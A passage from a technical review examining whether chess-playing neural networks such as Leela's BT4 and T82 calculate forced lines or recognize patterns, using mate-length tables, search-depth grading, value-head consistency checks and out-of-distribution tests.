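The best published figures on mate length come from a suite of Lichess puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built it in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* to measure BT4's strength without search. They sampled 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four, and 5,000 for mates in five because fewer were available. Miłosz and colleagues then tested the same network on the suite under full-line scoring, using the policy's top move and the true game history. They accepted any move that kept the forced mate. For mates in five, they used all 4,465 Lichess puzzles with a mate in exactly five, because the site's mate-in-five label also covers longer mates.

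The table gives their results and Lin and colleagues' own. It also includes *p**, the probability of playing the whole solution. The two ratio columns show each figure divided by the one for the next shorter mate.

| Mate in | Full line solved (Miłosz) | Ratio | *p**, geometric mean (Miłosz) | Ratio | Accuracy (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.94% | – | 0.915 | – | 99.6% |
| 2 | 98.82% | 98.9% | 0.819 | 0.90 | 97.0% |
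| 3 | 92.58% | 93.7% | 0.615 | 0.75 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.16% | 83.3% | 0.344 | 0.56 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 58.01% | 75.2% | 0.161 | 0.47 | 70.7% |

The compounding of errors described earlier explains only part of the fall in full-line scores. With a constant accuracy *q* per move, a network solves a mate in *N* with probability *q*ᴺ. BT4's score on mates in two implies a *q* of √0.9882, or 99.4%. At that rate it would solve 97.1% of mates in five, but it solves 58.01%. Its score on mates in five implies a *q* of 89.7%, at which it would miss about one in ten mates in one, whereas it misses about one in 1,700. No constant *q* fits all these scores, so the moves in longer mates must be harder to find.

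The ratios between solve rates at successive depths estimate how much harder the first move gets as the mate gets longer. After the right first move and the reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these remaining positions were as hard as the suite's mate-in-four puzzles, the network would solve 77.16% of them. Dividing its 58.01% solve rate on mates in five by 77.16% would then give a first-move accuracy of 75.2%. The same calculation gives 98.9% for mates in two, 93.7% for mates in three and 83.3% for mates in four.

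The puzzle sets aren't nested in this way. A mate in four that arises in the middle of a longer line was never chosen as a puzzle, and its most surprising move may already have been played. The real first-move accuracy is below 75.2% if such positions are easier than the mate-in-four puzzles, and above it if they are harder. The calculation also assumes that finding the first move is independent of finding the rest, which is probably wrong. In Razlighi and colleagues' test, the image model solved 38.3% of whole puzzles, compared with the 33.1% expected if its successes on separate moves were independent. A player that finds the first move is more likely than usual to find the others, which makes the ratios too high. BT4's first-move accuracy on mates in five can't be below 58.01%, because every solved line includes a correct first move. The true figure is probably between that and 75.2%,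 so the first move gets much harder as mates get longer.

The probabilities also support this, and they do so without assuming independence, because the geometric mean of a product equals the product of the geometric means. If the sets were nested, BT4 would typically give the first move a probability of 0.90 in a mate in two and 0.47 in a mate in five. Scoring the first move directly on the same puzzles would be better than either calculation.

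### Why the two sets of BT4 results differ

Both teams used the same released version of BT4, so their results should be close. Compared with Miłosz and colleagues, Lin and colleagues report lower accuracy on mates in one, two and three, almost the same accuracy on mates in four, and accuracy 12.7 points higher on mates in five. Crediting alternative mates would explain why Miłosz and colleagues' figures are higher on short mates, but not why they are lower on mates in five. The choice of puzzles makes that gap harder to explain, because any longer mates left in Lin and colleagues' mate-in-five set should have lowered their score.

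Lin and colleagues may have scored only the first move and given the network no game history, which would fit the results. First-move scoring would raise accuracy most on long lines, and missing history could lower it slightly at every length. This is a guess, but if it is right, their column directly measures first-move accuracy, and its fall from 99.6% to 70.7% does not come from errors compounding over successive moves.

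Their overall figure of 93.2% is also puzzling, because weighting the five groups by size gives 89.6%. The published figure is close to BT4's 93.5% on ordinary Lichess puzzles, so "all" may refer to a different set. Miłosz and colleagues' figures are safer to quote because their scoring rule is explicit. Both tables show the most important result here, that accuracy falls at every step.

### Failures that have nothing to do with depth

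Limited look-ahead can't explain some of BT4's errors. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can mate in one by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8% and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 at 26.1%. When they removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They conclude from their analysis of the network's internals that it gave too much weight to defensive considerations around that pawn.

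Errors of this kind are rare on mates in one, but there is no reason for them to disappear on longer mates. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on 100,000 ordinary puzzles and found that in 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong move, it ranked the right move second. This suggests that the network was more often choosing wrongly between two serious candidates than giving the winning move little weight. Its look-ahead could still be limited, since a network could favor a sacrifice for its general appearance without being able to confirm that it works.

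The scoring rule could also lower accuracy on longer mates. In the later positions of a long mate, another move may win easily without keeping the forced mate, for example by taking the queen. Full-line scoring counts that move as an error, but a value head trained on game results is trained to rate a mate in four and a slow but certain win equally. Longer mates give the network more opportunities to choose such a move. An experimenter could check this by running an engine on every failed line and separating moves that throw away the win from moves that only delay it.

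### Grading by required search depth

Razlighi and colleagues graded their 10,000 test puzzles with Stockfish 19, recording the shallowest depth up to 30 at which it chose the solution's first move. They scored their own models on that first move, using the answer after one refinement step, which was more accurate than the answer after the full process. The simple rule in the table plays checkmate if possible, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check. The copying program is the 16-position version of the retrieval program from the previous section.

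| Required depth | Puzzles | Video model | Image model | Simple rule | Copying program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 29.2% |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 23.4% | 19.4% |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 23.6% | 20.3% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% | 37.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% |

Seven puzzles are missing because Stockfish never chose the published answer. Six of them are mates in one where another move also mates.

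Stockfish solves more than three quarters of the puzzles at depth 1, but depth 1 in a modern engine involves much more than one move of look-ahead. After the nominal one ply, Stockfish keeps following captures until the position is quiet, so it can reach the end of an exchange that lasts several plies. It then scores the final position with a neural network trained on deeper searches, and that score can reflect danger to a king even when the search hasn't found the mate. The simple rule finds only 42.3% of the depth-1 answers, which shows that many of these puzzles aren't obvious.

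Required depth is therefore the amount of search needed on top of Stockfish's own pattern recognition. On this reading, ordinary puzzle scores are weak evidence of look-ahead. An engine that recognizes patterns and resolves captures can find about 77% of the answers, and a player that found every answer up to depth 5 and none beyond it would still score 95.3% on the first move. The team spread the puzzles across eight rating bands, from below 1000 to above 2500, so the set isn't an easy one.

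The video model's accuracy drops by about 22 points between depth 1 and depths 2–3, then hardly changes. The deeper groups contain so few puzzles that the margin of error grows from about ±3 points at depths 2–3 to ±8 at depths 10–30, which is too wide to establish whether accuracy rises or falls with further depth. The simple rule also loses about 19 points between the first two groups, which suggests that much of the model's drop comes from having fewer puzzles that an obvious capture or check solves. The model's lead over the rule stays between 20 and 27 points at all depths.

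Razlighi and colleagues conclude that their models do much better than shallow rules on positions that an engine solves only by searching deeply, and their results support this. On the 462 puzzles with a required depth of 6 or more, the video model finds 42.2% of the moves, compared with 20.6% for the simple rule. On the 139 of these that also involve a sacrifice, the model finds 42.4%, and no baseline exceeds 22.3%. These results don't show that the models look ahead. Accuracy should be lower at depth 20 than at depth 3 if a player follows lines move by move, but not necessarily if it recognizes patterns. The level part of the accuracy curve therefore fits recognition better, unless required depth is a poor measure of how long the important line is.

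### The same models, graded by length

When the same puzzles are graded by mate length, both models find the first move less often as the mates get longer. The video model finds it in 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two, 76.7% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer mates. The image model's figures are 90.4%, 85.3%, 69.6% and 64.4%. The longest group has only 90 puzzles, so each model's last figure has a margin of about ±10 points, but the decline over the first three groups is clear.

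Even so, length doesn't seem to be the main source of difficulty. On puzzles that don't end in mate, the video model's accuracy is 57.5%, lower than on mates in four or more. It apparently finds the start of a long mating attack more easily than a typical move that wins material. A checked king and few legal replies may be easy features to learn, or mating attacks may look more alike.

Grading by solution length gives a third result. The video model solves the full line in 49.4% of puzzles with two solver's moves, 25.8% of those with three and 12.3% of those with four or more. The first move doesn't get harder between the last two groups, since first-move accuracy is 57.4% on puzzles with three solver's moves and 57.1% on longer ones. The full-line score halves because there are more moves to get right, though on its own it might suggest that the model reaches its limit around the third move.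 Compounding could account for nearly all of this decline, but it accounts for little of BT4's decline on mates.

The team also compared deep and shallow puzzles with similar human ratings. Puzzles that need depth 6 or more have an average rating of 2,232, compared with 1,649 for the rest. Within rating bands, the video model's solve rate is only 2.4 percentage points lower on the deep puzzles, and the image model's is 8.3 points lower. Much of the apparent depth effect therefore goes along with human difficulty. But if people find a puzzle hard because the line is long, holding the rating constant also hides part of the effect of length.

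Connect Four avoids the problem of choosing an engine, because a solver can calculate exactly how many moves a forced win takes. On positions without an immediate win or threat, the image model keeps the win 81.5% of the time when winning takes one to three of its own moves, 84.9% for four to seven, 79.5% for eight to eleven, and 72.5% for twelve or more. Accuracy falls for the longest wins, but a model that examined lines one move at a time would have to be remarkably good at it to lose so little accuracy.

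### Does a fixed number of layers set a limit?

BT4, like T82, has 15 layers. If following a line takes at least one layer per ply, the network can't follow lines longer than 15 plies. If it takes at least two, the limit is seven. Accuracy should then stay high up to some depth and drop suddenly to the level that recognition alone can achieve. An experimenter could look for this drop in the mate results.

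The estimated first-move accuracy falls by 5.2 points from mates in two to mates in three, by 10.4 from three to four, and by 8.1 from four to five. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that traces of future moves in T82 faded with distance, and suggests that the seventh ply, the last move of a mate in four, was near the network's limit. If BT4 had the same limit, it shouldn't be able to follow a mate in five to the end, but it still solves 58% of them, with no unusual drop at that length. It may recognize these mates, or look ahead part of the way and judge the position it reaches. BT4 is also a larger network, so its limit may be different.

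A smooth decline doesn't rule out a sharp limit either. Some lines may need more layers per ply than others, and averaging over them would blend many separate limits into a gentle slope. The T82 study found something similar inside the network. It grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square, as the knight and the capturing pawn do in the running example. Among five-ply lines, information about the fifth move mattered a great deal in some groups and hardly at all in others, so the same network may have to compute quite different things for two mates of equal length.

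Further training can also improve a network's accuracy on deeper puzzles without adding layers. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for another 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. All eight versions they report did better than the original on mates in four, where the original scored 77.16% and the best new version scored 81.62%. The original score was therefore below the limit for a 15-layer network.

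Razlighi and colleagues provide a cleaner example from a maze-like task. Each map has two corridors of equal length, one of which is blocked by a wall some distance ahead, and the video model has to choose the open corridor at the fork. After training only on the correct first move, it chose correctly 99.4% of the time with the wall one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three. From five cells on, it was guessing. Different or longer training largely removed this apparent limit on look-ahead. When the same architecture was trained for the same number of steps to draw the next eight moves, it was right at least 99% of the time up to eight cells and 91.6% at twelve. The version trained only on first moves solved every test map after eight times as much training.

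How accuracy falls as the forced line gets longer doesn't identify the cause. A sudden drop may only mean that the network hasn't had enough training on long lines, and a gradual decline could come from a depth limit that varies from line to line.

### Other reasons why deep puzzles are hard

Recognition also predicts a decline with depth, because deeper patterns are rarer. The 4,465 mates in exactly five make up fewer than one in a thousand of the well over five million puzzles in the Lichess database. BT4 learned from self-play, not from Lichess puzzles, but long forced mates are presumably uncommon in its games too. A long mate also combines more conditions, since every flight square and possible block has to be right at every step. A network therefore needs more examples to learn the pattern.

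A line is easier to calculate when its moves are more forced, which can offset its length. A nine-ply line requires very little choice if every move gives check and every check has one legal reply, while a five-ply line with one quiet move in the middle may involve dozens of branches. Puzzles need a definite answer, so puzzle collections probably favor long lines that are unusually forced. If so, long mates in these collections are easier to calculate than long mates in general, and a depth test will make a calculating network look better than it is.

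The type of first move also matters. Sacrifices and quiet moves surprise people, and a network that has learned what strong players usually do may give them lower probability than plain captures. If long mates start with such moves more often, accuracy will fall with length even for a network that never looks past its first move. Razlighi and colleagues' results suggest that the type of move has a large effect. Their simple rule finds 38.0% of all answers but only 26.8% in puzzles tagged as sacrifices. The tag covers the whole line, and the solver gives up material on the first move in 699 of the 1,001 tagged puzzles, so experimenters should check the first move of each puzzle instead of relying on the tag.

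The way researchers choose puzzles can also create or hide a depth effect. In the filtered set from the T82 studies, for example, the deep puzzles are those that happened to suit T82. Composers of chess problems prize surprising first moves at every length, which may be one reason the composed mates in p.b.'s experiment did not get harder with depth.

### A matched design

A better experiment would vary length while keeping the other sources of difficulty as constant as possible. Forced mates are the best starting point, because an engine can prove their length and confirm that only one first move works. The experimenter would score only the first move, record the probability the network assigns to it, and keep every puzzle whether or not the network solves it.

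The puzzles could then be sorted by three properties, with two levels each:

- **Length:** mates in two or mates in four.
- **Frequency:** common or rare motifs, judged by how often the same arrangement of pieces around the king leads to mate in a large collection of games, ideally the training games themselves.
- **Forcedness:** one legal reply at every turn, or at least one turn with several replies.

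This gives eight groups. Within each, the experimenter would match mates in two with mates in four on the type of first move (sacrifice, capture, other check or quiet move), the number of plausible alternatives and the probability a much smaller network assigns to the solution. Matching on that probability controls for surprise better than matching on move type alone. It shouldn't be too strict, because a small network may itself look ahead a little, and strict matching would then remove part of the effect under study. Matching on which moves share a square would control for the differences found in T82.

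If accuracy is around 80%, measuring the difference between two groups to within ±3 points requires about 1,400 puzzles per group, or some 11,000 in all. There should be enough mates in two and four for this, although the groups with rare motifs and several replies may be hard to fill. Exact mates in five are too scarce for the full design.

Motif frequency should affect accuracy most in a network that recognizes patterns. Length should affect it most in a network that looks ahead, even among common motifs with one reply at every turn. A network that searches should also lose accuracy when there are more replies to check. The most informative result would be an interaction in which length made no difference for common motifs but a large difference for rare ones. The network might then be recognizing familiar mates and trying to calculate the rest. But it might also just need more examples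 to learn long patterns than short ones, so this result would be only suggestive.

Frequency is the hardest property to match, because a program may group together two mates that the network represents differently. One solution is to compare positions from the same line. After each correct move and reply, a mate in four becomes a mate in three, then in two, then in one, with nearly the same pieces and the same final mate. Testing the network on each position separately shows how accuracy changes as the mate gets closer. However, the early moves may include the sacrifice, which would make the later positions easier for reasons other than length.

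The experimenter can also extend a line backward. In the running example, White might first have to give a check that drives the black king into the corner, after which the knight sacrifice and rook mate follow as before. This adds two plies without changing the final combination. However, a network could play the new check because checks are often good, so the position also needs a second check that looks just as natural but lets the king escape. The right choice then depends on what happens after the king moves, and repeating the extension moves that difference further from the first move. If accuracy stays high as the distance grows, a limit on look-ahead is unlikely to explain failures on long puzzles. If accuracy falls steadily toward 50% while the network still solves the short combination every time, the network can play the motif but often fails to connect it to a move several plies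 earlier.

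## Checking whether the move, the evaluation and the follow-up agree

A player who moves the knight to g6 because they saw the rook mate on h4 also knows that White is winning and that the rook goes to h4 after the pawn takes the knight. A player who chose the knight move because it looked promising may not know either of these things. Leela's networks output an evaluation with every move, so an experimenter can check whether a network that chooses the winning move also evaluates the position as won. The experimenter can also play the first moves of the solution and check whether the network finishes the combination.

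### The composed-problem experiment

p.b. published a check of the evaluations in September 2024. The material was 193,704 chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent such positions and usually try to make the first move hard to guess. p.b. expected them to be somewhat unlike Leela's training positions, which should make a failure to generalize easier to notice.

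After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems in which White moves and wins. Many were unsuitable because White has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten.

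Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. If it had done so by following the line to mate, the value head should have given White a win probability near 100%. It gave about 40% for the mates the policy solved and about 30% for those it missed. p.b. points out that people usually become less sure of a solution as it gets longer, since a mate in eight offers twice as many chances to overlook something as a mate in four, but Leela's figure for solved mates was about the same at every depth.

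Accuracy didn't decline with depth either. Leela solved the deeper mates more often, and p.b. suggests this is because a short problem has few later moves, so its composer has to put the surprise into the first one.

The effect of material is harder to reconcile with calculation. Even among the problems Leela solved, its average win probability fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material. Checkmate wins regardless of material, so a player who had found the mate would ignore the deficit. p.b. adds that the gap between 40% and 30% may come from differences between the solved and unsolved positions rather than from Leela having found anything.

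p.b. infers that Leela recognizes many tactical motifs that might combine into something good, without working out the winning line. The post rules out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of Leela's puzzle skill, but concedes that the results also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps.

The averages give a rough estimate of how often that could happen. Suppose Leela followed the line to mate in a fraction *f* of the problems it solved and gave those a win probability of 95%, but gave the other solved problems 30%, the same as the unsolved ones. The average for solved problems is 40%, so 0.95*f* + 0.30(1 − *f*) = 0.40, and *f* is about 15%. If finding the mate raised the win probability only to 70%, *f* would be 25%. Either way, Leela would have reached most of its solutions without finding the mate. This assumes that the value head's estimate rises whenever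 the network finds a mate.

The results for separate depths are less certain than the overall averages. If the 1,274 mates were spread evenly over lengths from two to nine, there would be about 160 of each length. With that many problems and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±8 points, so some of the rise with depth could be chance. A fall as steep as BT4's on Lichess mates would still have been visible.

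### Were the first moves too easy to guess?

One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied that the puzzles were probably so hard that Leela often couldn't work them out. It would then have found many first moves partly by luck, because a move can look natural even to a player who doesn't see why it wins. If so, the low evaluations are expected, and they are little evidence about puzzles that Leela can work out.

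The team's filter for its Lichess puzzles was meant to exclude such cases. It kept only puzzles where a much weaker network gave the right move a probability below 5% and T82 gave it more than 50%. If the reply is right, this filter should strengthen the link between finding the move and rating the position as won.

The author also predicted that, on the composed problems, the weaker network would give the right first move a fair amount of probability and T82 would be less confident than on the team's own puzzles. The author expected T82 to go wrong later in the line fairly often, even after a correct first move, and suggested more tentatively that finding the first move might have little to do with finding the rest. The author thus largely accepted p.b.'s account of the composed problems, but they disagree about how far it applies to other puzzles.

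p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected an objection. Critics could say that the filter selects puzzles transformers are bad at, so it would be no surprise if a larger transformer did badly too. That would be a serious problem for a test of accuracy. It matters less here, because the check compares the evaluations of solved and unsolved puzzles, and a hard set can still show a large difference between them.

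Either side could have settled the point with fairly little work. p.b. had a second set of puzzles, taken from Lichess games, and said they might analyze it. The author offered to test the predictions on the composed problems. Neither appears to have published a result.

### Two heads with different targets

A correct move might also come with a low evaluation because Leela's policy head learns from search records and its value head from game results. The policy head can therefore learn to favor a sacrifice without the value head learning to evaluate it as winning. The value head also predicts the results of games between imperfect players. If those players often miss a long mate, a win probability well below 100% is an accurate forecast.

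Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trace such disagreements to AlphaZero's training objective. The network learns by minimizing

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* the value head's prediction. π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the policy's probability for it. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. No term compares *v* with *p*, so nothing penalizes the network directly for choosing a winning move and predicting a loss.

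The team trained AlphaZero on small games, including tic-tac-toe, where a program can compare the network's evaluation of every legal position with the true one. With search, AlphaZero soon played tic-tac-toe perfectly, but its value head still made large errors. In some positions, the value head predicted a loss even though the policy had picked the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that came up rarely or never in training.

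This weakens p.b.'s inference, because composed problems are also unlike most positions in Leela's training. The value head may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar, whatever the policy head has computed. But tic-tac-toe networks are tiny, and Grupen and colleagues didn't test chess, so the size of this effect in Leela is unknown. Their result shows that a poor evaluation can't prove the policy found its moves without calculation, but it isn't evidence that the policy did calculate.

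The ChessBench transformers that score each legal move avoid the problem of separate targets because they use the same prediction to choose a move and to evaluate it. For a forced mate, that prediction should be 100%. If such a network chose the right sacrifice with a predicted win percentage of 45%, it would have picked the best move without recognizing the mate, and a second head could not explain the mismatch. Running p.b.'s check on these networks, with both ordinary and composed puzzles, would therefore remove two of the main objections.

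### Near misses on ordinary puzzles

Miłosz and colleagues came closest to a rerun when they recorded BT4's evaluations on the Lichess puzzles it failed. BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. It ranked the solution second in 71% of these positions and gave it a probability of at least 15% in about three quarters of them. The solution ranked sixth or lower in only 186.

BT4 therefore rarely misses a winning move completely, but it may have calculated only part of the line or ranked the move highly just because of how it looks. A control would help distinguish these possibilities. If BT4 ranked unsound sacrifices second just as often in similar positions, the solution's high rank would mostly reflect how such moves look. Miłosz and colleagues favor another explanation, based on reports that T82's middle layers sometimes select the winning move before later layers override it.

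The evaluations only partly help to choose between these accounts. After further training through self-play, the team's two best-anchored versions of BT4, whose training kept them close to the original policy, found the right move in 1,595 and 1,560 of the failed positions. Before this training, BT4's median evaluation of those positions was practically even, at 0.02 (the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss), although it typically gave the winning move a probability of about 30%.

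After the training, the new versions gave the winning moves 36 and 42 percentage points more probability on average, but their median evaluations rose only to 0.08 and 0.10. They now chose the winning move, often with high probability, and still rated the position as close to even. p.b. found the same pattern, but these puzzles came from ordinary games, so strange positions can't be the whole explanation.

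Separate training targets are also a weaker explanation for disagreement between the heads here than in Leela's original training, because the value head's estimate of the position after each self-play move drove the updates to both heads. Training raised the probability of moves that led to better evaluations than expected, and moved the value head's estimate of the earlier position toward its estimate of the later one. But the training was short, and the puzzles were ones that the original BT4 had failed, so they aren't typical of the puzzles it solves. A full version of the check would compare evaluations across all solved and unsolved puzzles, and report them separately for puzzles that are hard for a weaker network.

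Agreement between the heads would not prove look-ahead either. They share nearly all their layers, so a familiar mating pattern could raise the probabilities of both the knight move and a win. The check is mainly useful for finding winning moves that a network chose without assigning a high probability to a win.

### Following the evaluation through the line

An experimenter can compare the value head with itself instead of comparing two heads. Under best play, a position is worth the same before and after the best move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela against this rule on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela evaluated each position, then evaluated the position that followed its recommended move. Evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected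 score. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Positions searched per evaluation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Small differences are unavoidable because the result becomes less uncertain as a game goes on. But without search, the evaluation changes by more than 0.25 in one of every nine positions after the network plays its chosen move. If the network reliably took the consequences of its move into account, its evaluations would change much less. Searching 100 positions removes most of the large differences, so any look-ahead in a single pass does far less for consistency than a very small explicit search.

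Fluri and colleagues count rises and falls together, but they mean different things. A fall means that the network overrated the position or chose a bad move. In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move even with search, and its estimate of Black's winning chances then dropped from 68% to 0% because the move allowed White to mate. A rise after a correct move, which is the more interesting case on puzzles, means that the second evaluation reflects an advantage for White that the first did not.

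Suppose that, in the running example, a network gives White a 40% chance of winning in the original position, 45% after the knight check and 95% after the pawn takes the knight. The value head recognizes the rook mate when it is one move away, but not one forced capture earlier. The capture was Black's only legal move, so a network that followed even one forced reply would have given nearly the same evaluation before and after it. Fluri and colleagues ran this kind of check on positions with only one legal move. With 400 positions searched per evaluation, only 0.05% of the pairs differed by more than 0.25. Repeating the check without search would be a simple test of whether one forward pass can follow one forced ply.

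Recording the evaluation at every step of a longer mate would show how many moves before mate it usually jumps. If the distance were about the same for common and rare motifs, that would suggest a limit on look-ahead. If the jump came much earlier in common motifs, recognition would be the better explanation.

Miłosz and colleagues give six examples of what a second pass through the network can add. They chose positions where BT4 plays a wrong move, and had its value head evaluate the position after each candidate. In five of the six, the value head scored the winning move 17 to 50 percentage points higher than BT4's choice. One of these winning moves was a queen sacrifice leading to mate in three. The policy ranked it third, but the value head gave the position after it an expected score of 100%, compared with at most 62% for the alternatives. In the sixth position, a winning knight sacrifice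 received only 3%, so evaluating one move later wasn't enough to identify it. The examples are illustrations and not a random sample, but they show that a network can fail to choose a winning move even when its value head scores the resulting position highly.

### Playing on after the first move

The follow-up test uses the policy again, like full-line scoring, but the experimenter looks at the later moves separately from the first. If the network chose the first move because of a particular continuation, it should be able to find that continuation when it is fewer moves away.

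As with full-line scores, a correct continuation doesn't show that the network had already computed it in the first pass, because the network in Jenner and colleagues' study processes each position from scratch and stores no plan. After the pawn takes on g6, only a mate in one remains, and BT4 would almost certainly find it even if it had chosen the knight sacrifice at random. The policy output for the first position gives probabilities only for White's first move, so it doesn't include the later rook move.

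A failed follow-up is more informative than a successful one. If a network plays the sacrifice and then misses the mate that justifies it, it probably didn't choose the sacrifice because of that mate. Mates in two are of little use for this test, since almost every strong network will finish them. Mates in four leave some room for errors, because the network still has to find a mate in three after the first reply, and BT4 fails about 7% of ordinary mates in three.

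The experimenter should also test the network on the second move in puzzles where it missed the first. Suppose it finds the first move in 600 of 1,000 puzzles, and the second move in 800 when given the position after the reply. If it finds the first move only by foreseeing the second, it should find the second in all 600 puzzles it started correctly and in 200 of the other 400. If the two successes are unrelated, it should find the second move in 80% of each group. The look-ahead paper's author expected something closer to equal rates on p.b.'s composed problems.

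A strong correlation between finding the first move and finding the follow-up could still come from shared difficulty. A puzzle with a common motif is easier at every step, so a network that only recognizes patterns will tend to get both moves right or both wrong. Comparing puzzles that have the same motif and length, and whose correct moves get similar probabilities from a weaker network, would remove some of this effect. Any remaining correlation would be better evidence of look-ahead, though the network could still have memorized a motif's first move and follow-up together.

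### Replies outside the main line

A published solution usually gives one defense, but a first move wins only if White has an answer to every defense. In a position where Black has four legal replies, the experimenter can play each in turn and have the network continue from there. The running example can't be used for this test because Black has only one reply.

A player that searched before sacrificing a piece would have checked every serious reply. One that looked ahead along a single line might have checked only the main reply, and one that recognized the motif might have checked none. Jenner and colleagues' evidence covers only the best line, so it doesn't settle whether a network checks other replies. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports signs inside T82 that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, which makes the behavioral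 test worth running.

Some replies lose faster than the main defense, and a network will find the shorter mates more easily. Others are moves that no strong player would make, so they lead to positions that are rare in the training games, and a network may fail there because of the unfamiliarity. The experimenter should therefore compare replies that leave mates of equal length, and give the same positions to a depth-limited engine, for which familiarity matters much less.

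The network answers each reply in a new pass, so even perfect answers can't show that the first pass took those replies into account. To test that, the experimenter has to change what happens after one of the side replies and see whether the probability of the first move changes. Suppose moving one black pawn turns a harmless side reply into a refutation of the sacrifice. A network that had taken the reply into account should then give the sacrifice much less probability, while one that had followed only the main line would keep playing it.

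## Testing on positions unlike the training data

A network that calculates should handle a strange position almost as well as an ordinary one with a solution of the same length, while one that relies on recognition should get worse as positions become less familiar. Testing this requires positions that are new to the network in ways that affect the choice of move.

Positions that nobody has played before are easy to find. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, simulated 50 games from strong engine moves and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million master games. The database contained most of the early positions, but coverage fell quickly and was lowest around move 30. There are roughly 10⁴³ possible positions, so almost every game reaches one that is new to the network, but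 the network can still recognize familiar patterns in it, such as a castled king or a pinned knight. Experimenters who want less familiar positions have three main options.

The most reliable way to test a network on unfamiliar positions is to exclude a whole class of positions from its training. The experimenter then knows that no position of that class was in the training data, but has to train the network, and only the feature that defines the class is guaranteed to be new. If the training data are public, the experimenter can instead measure how far each test position is from its nearest neighbor in the data, as the retrieval program described earlier does. A program can also generate boards that ordinary play would never reach, for example by scattering pieces at random. This works even when the training data are secret, but random boards differ from ordinary ones in many other ways,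 such as how often a king is in check. Composed problems, discussed earlier, have a similar drawback.

On a new board, a network can fail by playing an illegal move, playing a bad one, or starting a winning line and failing to finish it. Legality is the easiest to get right. It depends on how the piece moves and whether the move would leave the player's own king open to capture. Checking the king's safety resembles looking one ply ahead because it concerns the position after the move, but a network can get the same answer by recognizing a simple pattern, such as a piece standing between its king and an enemy rook. Good moves may also come from recognition. Correct forced lines are the most relevant to calculation, subject to the earlier reservations about scoring and length.

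### A network that never saw an extra queen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used the exclusion method. They trained a 16-layer network with 270 million parameters on ChessBench positions by behavioral cloning, so it outputs a move in one pass. Before training, they removed the boards that only a pawn promotion can produce. On these boards, a player has more pieces of some type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same color. The filter removed about 2.5 million of 528 million boards, less than half a percent.

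The code picks the most probable of the network's 1,968 possible outputs without excluding illegal moves, so the experiment also tests whether the network plays legally. To measure move quality, the team checked whether the chosen move was Stockfish 17's first choice, or among its top ten, at a search depth of 20. Each set has 1,000 boards except the Chess960 set, which has 959 starting positions. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns.

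| Test set | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's first ten | Full line solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| Lichess puzzles from the excluded class | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary boards from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% | – |
| Boards from games, extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% | – |
| Boards from games, same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% | – |
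| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% | – |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% | – |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% | – |

In the last and strangest set, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, all placed at random, against a bare black king. Nine in ten of the network's moves are still legal, although only a few percent of its possible outputs are legal moves in these positions. The network must have learned how a knight moves separately from the boards on which it saw knights. On the puzzles from the excluded class, it made only four illegal moves, all attempts to move a pinned piece, and 342 of those puzzles had a pinned piece on the board.

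First-choice agreement is 2.8 points lower on the excluded puzzles than on the ordinary ones, and full-line accuracy is 4.1 points lower. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the margin of error on either difference is about 4 points, so chance could account for most or all of both. The excluded puzzles also have slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves versus 3.7, which may hide a little of the drop. Dividing full-line accuracy by first-choice agreement suggests that, of the puzzles the network started correctly, it finished about 83% of the ordinary ones and 81% of the excluded ones.

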